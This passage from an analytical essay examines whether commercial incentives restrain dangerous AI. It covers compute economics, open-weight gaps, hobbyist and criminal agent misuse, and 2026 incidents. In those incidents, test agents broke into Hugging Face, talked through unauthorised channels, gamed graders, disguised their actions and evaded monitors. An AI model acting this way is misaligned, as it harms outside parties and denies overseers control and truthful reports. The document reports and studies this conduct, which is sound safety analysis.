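The group may not benefit from future innovations, because the next one might help only in training runs that cost billions. The group may also fail to recognise an important idea, because a method that works very well at a large scale can look useless in a small, cheap experiment.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the evidence but explains it differently. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large amounts of compute because their employers kept giving them more. If compute had been scarce, they might have looked harder for algorithms that work well with little of it. This explanation is plausible, and if true it would help builders with little money in a downturn, but it is hard to test while compute keeps growing.

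### What if the large firms stop spending?

The waits in the table are based on rates measured while companies were rapidly increasing their spending, which is a serious weakness when the question is what happens if commercial incentives turn against frontier AI. A fall in investment would leave less money for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much this would matter. It starts from the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons for software tasks grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and so did the compute that companies used for research and training.

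In their model, A is the quality of algorithms and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. Algorithms improve at a rate of

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The positive number β allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth rate of compute for experiments therefore halves the rate at which algorithms improve. Every wait in the table's middle column would then double for the group with $10 million, to 8.4, 5.1 and 3.3 years. If E stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more slowly each year.

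Slower growth in compute could also delay more capable frontier agents. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. They forecast that agents would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033, rather than in 2029 as the existing trend implies. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years.

Their evidence is limited. They checked one prediction of the model on two families of language models, and it held reasonably well, with some levelling off among the largest. They also estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, but their 95 per cent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

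The largest uncertainty is their assumption that progress depends on compute rather than on the number or skill of researchers. When the model includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But if AI systems can do research themselves, algorithms might improve quickly even on a fixed stock of chips. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, predicts that limits on compute will slow agents' progress somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms will partly make up for it. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours.

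Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, depends even more directly on other people's spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that it lets a developer match the stronger model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The savings can be much greater for a narrow ability, but they shrink as the new model gets smaller. When DeepSeek trained other models on the outputs of its R1 model, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent on a mathematics competition and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for R1 itself.

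A frontier company could stop followers from learning from its best models by keeping those models to itself or selling access only to customers it trusts. If it stopped making better models, followers could still catch up with the last one but would then have nobody to learn from. The 16-fold rate therefore applies only to followers, and a group working alone should expect much slower progress.

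A collapse in investment would also make chips cheaper, because bankrupt companies would sell theirs. If prices fell to a fifth of their previous level, that would help the group as much as about eleven months of algorithmic progress at 6-fold a year. The group would still have the published research and every set of weights that anyone had downloaded. Unfavourable commercial incentives could therefore do a lot to delay abilities beyond today's frontier, but would do little about abilities that people already have on their own computers.

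### Waiting for somebody else to release the weights

A group that can use an open-weight model only has to wait until a developer releases one that is good enough, not until training costs fall 100-fold.

Recent estimates suggest that open-weight models trail closed ones by months. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to May 2026 with earlier closed models, using an index that combines many tests, and found that the open models were four months behind on average. This counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is better by more than statistical error could explain. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the gap is six months.

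In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The tests included 70 short tasks and several longer attacks on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and about as well on the simulated networks as one from nearly seven months earlier. These networks had no defenders watching for an intruder, so success on them does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

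The narrower gap may not last. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, and two closed models released that April were some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had measured. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at 6 to 7 months.

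Other tests suggest that open models are further behind in general. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis of 17 sets of tests, finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily see. It also finds that the gap has grown since January 2025. Developers of open models may be training too closely on public tests. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own figure may be too low. Another is that companies do not always release their best closed models.

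These comparisons may also miss what a model can do as an agent. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that CAISI and Epoch AI test models with simple software rather than the more elaborate scaffolding that developers train them to use. The consultancy SemiAnalysis looks at paid work instead. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

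Even the longest of these gaps, ten months, is shorter than any wait in the table. Using the model is also cheap. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 at advertised prices with the closed models tested, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a model from DeepSeek. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards.

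But this route depends on a company paying for the training and then giving away the model. The companies that do so mostly have commercial reasons, such as attracting users or weakening a rival, and these reasons can change. Epoch AI reports that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and that Meta has gone back and forth. If every leading developer stopped releasing weights, the group would keep today's open models but would again have to wait for cheaper training to get anything better.

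### What public money has built

Universities and charities have trained language models without needing to sell them. Their results show roughly what a few million dollars can achieve.

| Model | Builder | Released | Roughly comparable model | One of the best models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international research project | July 2022 | GPT-3 (2020) | Google's PaLM |
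| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI | March 2025 | GPT-4o mini (2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Apertus | Two Swiss universities and a national computing centre | September 2025 | Llama 3 (2024) | GPT-5 |

More than a thousand researchers worked on the language model BLOOM, and the French state gave them about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. The model had slightly more parameters than GPT-3 and covered 46 languages, but usually did a little worse than GPT-3 in English. It used about 15 per cent as much compute as PaLM.

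The Allen Institute compared OLMo 2 with commercial models on tests it chose itself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* scores GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, about level with the original GPT-4 from March 2023. By this comparison, OLMo 2 was about two years behind the frontier.

Apertus is the closest real case to the group with $10 million. Its largest version took about 6.7 × 10^24 operations to train, about a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month earlier. That much computing would cost a little under $10 million at the rental price used above. Apertus was about as capable as an open-weight model that Meta had released the year before, so anyone who only wanted that ability could have downloaded Meta's model for free.

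These projects trained their models from scratch, but much of the text they used came from collections that other groups had compiled. Companies supplied the chips, much of the training software and, in Google's case, the transformer design. The start-up Hugging Face also coordinated BLOOM. The Allen Institute later relied more directly on other developers, whose models produced part of the training data for Olmo 3, released in November 2025. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text. The institute put the computing cost of the main version at about $2.75 million.

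None of the three teams was trying to make a dangerous agent, so their models may understate what the same money could buy. The Swiss team spent much of its effort on covering more than a thousand languages and leaving out text that website owners did not want used. A group that cared only about hacking would do neither. Academics can also copy a narrow ability quickly when they concentrate on it. A small team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had shared only limited information.

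### Hobbyists

In April 2023 an anonymous programmer launched ChaosGPT, an agent whose goals were to destroy humanity, dominate the world, cause chaos, manipulate people and live forever. The agent searched the internet for powerful weapons and made notes about the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused, and it posted threats on Twitter until Twitter suspended the account. It acquired no weapons and, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody.

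ChaosGPT's programmer contributed little more than its list of goals. The scaffolding was Auto-GPT, a free program that another developer had published about a week earlier, and the underlying models were OpenAI's. ChaosGPT was probably a joke or a stunt, but it shows that somebody will give an agent extremely harmful goals almost as soon as doing so is easy. It failed because the model could not plan or carry out anything difficult, so its failure is no reason to expect the same goals to be harmless in a much more capable agent.

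OpenClaw is a far more useful hobby project. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had already built a successful software company, wrote the first version in November 2025 for his own use. It runs on the owner's computer and connects a language model to messages, files and a web browser. It can also start work at set times without anyone asking. Steinberger published it for free, and within a few months a very large number of people were using it. OpenAI hired him in February 2026.

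That month Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a popular plotting library, rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted. The agent then published an article accusing him of prejudice against AI. Its anonymous owner later denied telling it to. The harm was small, but the agent had attacked a stranger's reputation with little supervision from its owner, who had no commercial reason to run it.

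With OpenClaw, Steinberger built a very good connection between a model and the rest of a person's digital life. Commercial models, usually Anthropic's or OpenAI's, did the planning, writing and programming, and they had cost billions to develop. OpenClaw is therefore strong evidence that one person can turn an existing model into a widely used agent at little cost, but it is not evidence that a person could build the model alone. Users can replace the commercial models with an open-weight one, so neither company can switch OpenClaw off altogether.

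In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network on which OpenClaw agents post and reply to one another. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from an organisation that sells a rival vision of agent networks, cites more than 770,000 registered agents, about 90,700 of them active in the first three weeks. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered by early February. It also found that a badly configured database had exposed the agents' login keys. Anyone who found the keys could have taken over the accounts.

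Journalists paid most attention to posts in which agents founded a religion or discussed hiding from people. Owners probably wrote many of these posts themselves or told their agents what to write. The exposed keys worry me more than these posts. Schlicht supplied the website and the owners paid for the models, which created a large network of agents without any company deciding it was safe or profitable.

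### Criminals and spies

A criminal who steals money expects a profit, so the proceeds belong under B in the build condition even though they don't come from honest customers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The agent helped the criminal break into the networks, choose which data to take and decide how much to demand.

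Three months later Anthropic described a larger operation, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had set up the same coding agent to attack about thirty companies and government bodies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets, built the scaffolding and approved the most important steps. They also lied to the model about what the work was for. The agent sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

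Both accounts come from the company whose product the attackers used, and outsiders could not check most of the details. But they fit the pattern of the hobby projects, in which the user supplies the purpose and the scaffolding, and a commercial model supplies most of the skill. A hacker can now rent that kind of skill by the month, whereas Aum Shinrikyo could not buy it for its biological weapons.

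Anthropic noticed these attacks and closed the accounts, which nobody could have done if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines. Until open-weight models catch up with the best closed models, defenders have some time to use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses.

That time is useful only if the fixes reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

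## Dangerous abilities that arrive with useful ones

The criminals and spies who misused Anthropic's coding agent used a skill that the company sells to programmers. If learning to write software also teaches a model to break into it, the dangerous ability adds nothing to C, the cost of building, and a market can produce that ability even if no customer wants it. The evidence that models have such abilities is much clearer than the evidence about whether they tend to use them without being asked.

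### Where one model's hacking skill came from

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic did not explicitly train it for this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, the firm with the network-repair agent may be unable to build one that can repair networks but not attack them.

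The change was sudden. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, and by morning they had a working attack.

Skill at fixing flaws does not always come with skill at exploiting them. In March, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so for a time customers could buy a model that was good at repair but poor at attack. A large general improvement later brought the two skills together again.

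Some accounts go further than Anthropic did. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Carlini and colleagues claim only that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to have these abilities. The model could still have received a lot of indirect training, since public code and the discussion around it contain a lot about security flaws, and looking for bugs is ordinary programming work. Anthropic's explanation is plausible but hard to check, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

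### How capable the models are

Outsiders have tested this ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test in which a model has to carry out a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Kumail Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). It also completed a second simulated network, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

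As in AISI's tests of open-weight models, nobody was defending the networks. The model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. AISI's staff had told the model to attack, so the results do not show what it does without instructions.

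OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably more capable still. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach this level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and a company may enjoy advertising how powerful its product is. But the rating also required stronger safeguards during development and before release, which gave OpenAI a reason to avoid it.

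In August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. A developer may therefore learn how dangerous a model is after paying most of its development cost. That money is spent whether or not the developer releases the model, so the commercial case for release is stronger than the original case for building it.

The next developer will find it harder to claim that its model's hacking ability was a surprise. OpenAI had treated its models as High, the level below Critical, since February. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. A firm that follows these figures cannot predict exactly what its next model will do, but it can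 expect the model to be better at hacking and decide beforehand whether it is willing to own such a model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to produce a working attack. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. But some of them communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and no person had told either model to attack Hugging Face.

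OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700, at most a few per cent of all the agents launched, worked together to attack Hugging Face.

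The agents were trying to pass the test, but the two investigations describe their aim differently. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that they were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' messages and written reasoning that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the right answers but expected the scorer to reject any they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

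Some of the agents wrote that attacking an outside company was beyond their task but carried on anyway. One held back until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, and others refused to take part.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report. They say they stand by their conclusions, but that they edited the report with the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in mind. Their counts are more trustworthy than any explanation of why the agents acted as they did, since a model's written reasoning may not include everything that affects its behaviour.

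### What training had rewarded

OpenAI then reviewed the training of the model that led the attack. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, though the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and also received a reward. Cheating and this sort of interference became more common as training went on.

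OpenAI wanted agents that finish their tasks, and its customers want the same. It had no use for agents that break into the machines around them, but its scoring programs could not always distinguish a clever solution from a break-in. People sometimes find this hard too, since a customer may be delighted when an agent finds a shortcut.

Customers also value persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is not much use for a task that takes days. But 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the ExploitGym test (198 of 898), and some may have been impossible. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to end up on the board.

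OpenAI also trains its models to divide large jobs among several agents, which communicate through an official channel. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating carried over to channels it had not authorised. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

This supports the claim that a market can produce a dangerous tendency without anyone wanting it, because each part grew out of something customers pay for. But the evidence is observational, since OpenAI searched old records for behaviour it already knew had gone wrong. Cheating may also have risen simply because the model became more capable and found more ways to cheat. To tell how much the rewards contributed, OpenAI would have to compare the model with a copy trained on the same tasks without any reward for cheating.

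### Other tests that reached real targets

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. This happened in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The tests should have taken place in isolated, fictional settings, but a set-up mistake had left real systems within reach. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real.

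AISI had a similar problem in late July. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Some agents sent malicious files to real people. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted at length by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The paper leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

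According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, so the agents had not escaped from anything. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what the agents did "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted.

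| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total examined or launched | Tens of thousands of agents | 141,006 runs | 122 runs |
| Number that acted against real targets without permission | About 700 agents | 6 runs | 10 runs |
| Share | A few per cent at most | About 0.004% | 8% |
| Did the tester intend internet access? | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Intrusion at Hugging Face | Access to three organisations' systems | Attempts failed |

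The shares differ by a factor of about 2,000, more because the tests differed than because the models did. AISI used one kind of challenge with the internet switched on, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have reached the internet. None of the figures is an estimate of how often a customer's agent would do such a thing. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures do not establish a pattern across the industry, and AISI's incident involved models from the same two companies.

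The agents were working for testers, so customers could not have prevented any of this. Much of the harm fell on strangers. Trout expected markets to do little about this kind of accident.

### Is hacking skill a by-product or a product?

A sceptic could reply that there is commercial demand for hacking skill, so Mythos Preview is a poor example of an unwanted ability. Defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, and a working attack shows them which flaws are serious. Anthropic gave Apple, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. It subsidised their use with $100 million of credits, but it also set a price of $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes.

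Using AI to find software flaws can be good value. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 running the model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. OpenAI likewise plans to give defenders wider access to Astra's hacking skills through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Developers who want to sell this skill can also train models for it directly. For the kind of flaw that Carlini and colleagues mostly studied, existing tools can distinguish real flaws from false alarms, so a program can check a model's results and reward it for finding real ones. Companies may therefore train later models for this skill on purpose, even if it first appeared as a by-product.

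I think the sceptic is right about this, but the point gives little comfort to anyone who relies on the market for safety, because companies either build hacking skill by accident or have a commercial incentive to build it. The difference matters more for predicting other abilities. Security firms pay for hacking skill, so its appearance in models is weak evidence about whether they will acquire abilities that nobody would buy.

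Some of the agents' actions in July are better evidence on that question. Few customers would pay for an agent that falsifies the record of its own work. Yet Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says the agents were trying to fool automatic graders, and it found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. Even so, the agents had become both able and willing to disguise their actions without demand from customers.

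### How much do missing safeguards explain?

The agents in these tests lacked many of the protections of a commercial product. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the machines around it during ExploitGym, and found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. It also found that a second model, which reviews an agent's risky actions in some OpenAI products, would have flagged many of the actions in the attack.

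This is strong evidence that the July attack is a poor guide to how the same models behave for paying customers, but weaker evidence that a hundredfold improvement makes an incident a hundred times less likely. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an attack that others then join. About 20 will start one, so an attack is practically certain. If the chance per agent falls 100-fold, there is still an 18 per cent chance that at least one agent will start an attack. In OpenAI's case, one agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others joined it within a few hours.

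A developer has to test a model without its safety filters to learn the most it can do, so missing safeguards are not peculiar to these few tests. Ordinary work inside the company carries risks too. Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview only after its own staff began using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A short review before that wider internal use had not revealed it. A dangerous model may therefore spend months inside the company without its full safeguards before any customer can judge it.

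### Can developers train the behaviour out?

The best evidence that they can comes from Astra. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets that agents were not allowed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, although it is better at hacking than Sol, and it solved some of the tasks by permitted means. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

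If these results hold up elsewhere, they are evidence that dangerous tendencies need not grow along with ability. They also suggest that markets could help, because businesses prefer agents that keep to their instructions. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason, as well as a moral one, to train agents to do so.

But OpenAI designed the tempting test in response to the Hugging Face attack. A model can learn to avoid one well-known kind of misconduct and still misbehave in a situation its training did not cover. A perfect score also does not rule out rare failures, just as the bank's trial of a thousand repairs did not. After 100 tests without an attempt, the true rate of attempts could still be about 3 per cent, or 600 agents out of 20,000.

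Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has not concluded that Astra does this without being told to, and says that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall. But a drop in the monitor's warnings is less reassuring when the monitor has become easier to fool.

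Anthropic's record is mixed too. It said that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions, and that the final version was greatly improved, though reckless and deceptive behaviour did not appear to be completely absent. The later Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test. AISI had switched off the filters, but that should not bring back a tendency that training had removed.

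### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Developers could test directly where hacking skill comes from by training two copies of a model, one normally and the other without security exercises and with as little security material as possible. If both copies could hack equally well, the skill would be a by-product of coding and reasoning, and a company could avoid it only by giving up much of what it sells. If the second copy were much worse at hacking but almost as good at programming, the company could remove much of the hacking skill and keep most of the programming ability. Buyers or regulators could then ask for the safer version, at least for customers who do not work in security.

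The most useful tests of models' tendencies would come from outsiders, involve situations unlike the July attack, and run both with and without safeguards. If each new model behaved better than the last on tests its developer had never seen, that would be good evidence that companies can train out dangerous behaviour even as ability grows. Improvement only on tests that resembled past incidents would mean that companies were learning to prevent each kind of accident only after it had happened.

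Records from ordinary use would show how much the safeguards achieve. A developer could publish how many agent tasks it had run for customers and for its own staff, and in how many of each an agent had gone beyond its permission. Outside researchers could check a sample. If most of the trouble comes from tests run without safeguards, the rate should be far lower among customers than in those tests, and should stay low as the number of tasks grows. The rate among staff would be just as important, because staff use a company's newest models before they go on sale.

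## Have commercial pressures held developers back?

Between April and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted the sale of some of their most capable models and interrupted the training of others. This is a natural experiment, but a rough one, because both companies faced strong commercial pressure throughout and there is no similar developer without that pressure to compare them with. Still, their conduct is the best record of what rich developers will give up when their own systems alarm them.

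### What would count as commercial restraint

A developer shows commercial restraint if it slows or withholds a system because releasing it would make the developer lose customers or investors, or pay damages. In the build condition, lost sales lower B and damages raise L.

A developer might also hold back because its leaders think release would be wrong, because its researchers threaten to leave, or because the system does not work well enough. These explanations overlap with the commercial one, since researchers are expensive to replace and a faulty product sells badly. Fear of regulation is easier to separate from commercial pressure in principle, because a company that holds back to avoid new rules is responding to a government. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a market would achieve alone.

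A company that cared only about profit would withhold a system that harmed its customers, but might release one that harmed only strangers. A company acting from conscience would sometimes hold back even when this clearly lost it money. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms may be an example, because Anthropic gave up a customer. Nolan reports that Anthropic has also warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. But Anthropic refused particular uses of a model and continued to develop more capable ones.

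Nearly all the reasons on record come from the companies. Both want the public to see them as responsible, and they were preparing to sell shares during these months.

### What stopped, and for how long

| Case in 2026 | What the company held back | Did development stop? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Sale to the general public | No | Anthropic widened access in June |
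| OpenAI, August | Some training before deployment, and its largest planned training run | In part | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | In part | Several weeks for the training environments |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Public access to its advanced hacking abilities | No | No fixed end |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Yes, for those models | 11 days |
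| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Public release planned for October | The decision concerned release | No fixed end |

### Restricting who can buy

Anthropic at first gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post, reports that in June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without similar safeguards. The restriction could therefore give defenders only a limited head start.

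Anthropic's decision to limit the model to approved customers may have been partly commercial. If criminals had used the model against hospitals, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and lost some of the reputation for safety that helps it attract customers and staff. But it still earned money from the approved customers, and a company short of computing capacity might prefer to sell an expensive model to a few large buyers first anyway. Development also continued, and Anthropic published a safety report on the model's successor, Mythos 5, in June.

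OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and sold a public version that has Astra's other abilities but refuses advanced hacking requests. This restriction probably cost OpenAI little revenue, because most customers don't want to attack anything. Astra's Critical rating also obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

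The best candidate for a case of commercial restraint is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Businesses would have good reason to reject such an agent, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and OpenAI found the fault before customers could. But a conscientious company would also have withheld the model, as would one that thought it was a bad product. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after the attack on Hugging Face.

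Like the network-repair agent whose launch the firm cancelled, GPT-6.1 Astra had already been built when OpenAI decided against releasing it. A developer can also use a withheld model to build the next one. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. A company that gives up sales of a model for months therefore loses much less than one that stops development.

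### Pausing training

OpenAI paused some training in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI began to roll out Astra six days later.

Anthropic took a narrower step after finding that its models had reached real companies' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments for several weeks. It could still train in the others.

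OpenAI's second pause went further. In September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed training and internal use on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors detecting them.

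Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

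Customers' wishes do little to explain the September pause, because the model that reached the internet was a research model. Fear of damages might explain more, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another break-in could have been expensive. OpenAI may also have feared a political reaction, because the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which its agents had probed American government websites. Or its leaders may simply have thought it reckless to continue. All of these were reasons to pause, so it is unclear which would have been enough alone.

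OpenAI's 11-day pause cost it fairly little. If all of its computing for research and training, which costs roughly $25 billion a year, had stood idle, the pause would have wasted about $750 million, or less than 2 per cent of the cash that OpenAI reportedly expected to use in 2026. The true figure must be lower, because OpenAI used some of the capacity to test its defences. Losing time to rivals might have hurt OpenAI more than losing the money, but 11 days is a small delay even in a close race.

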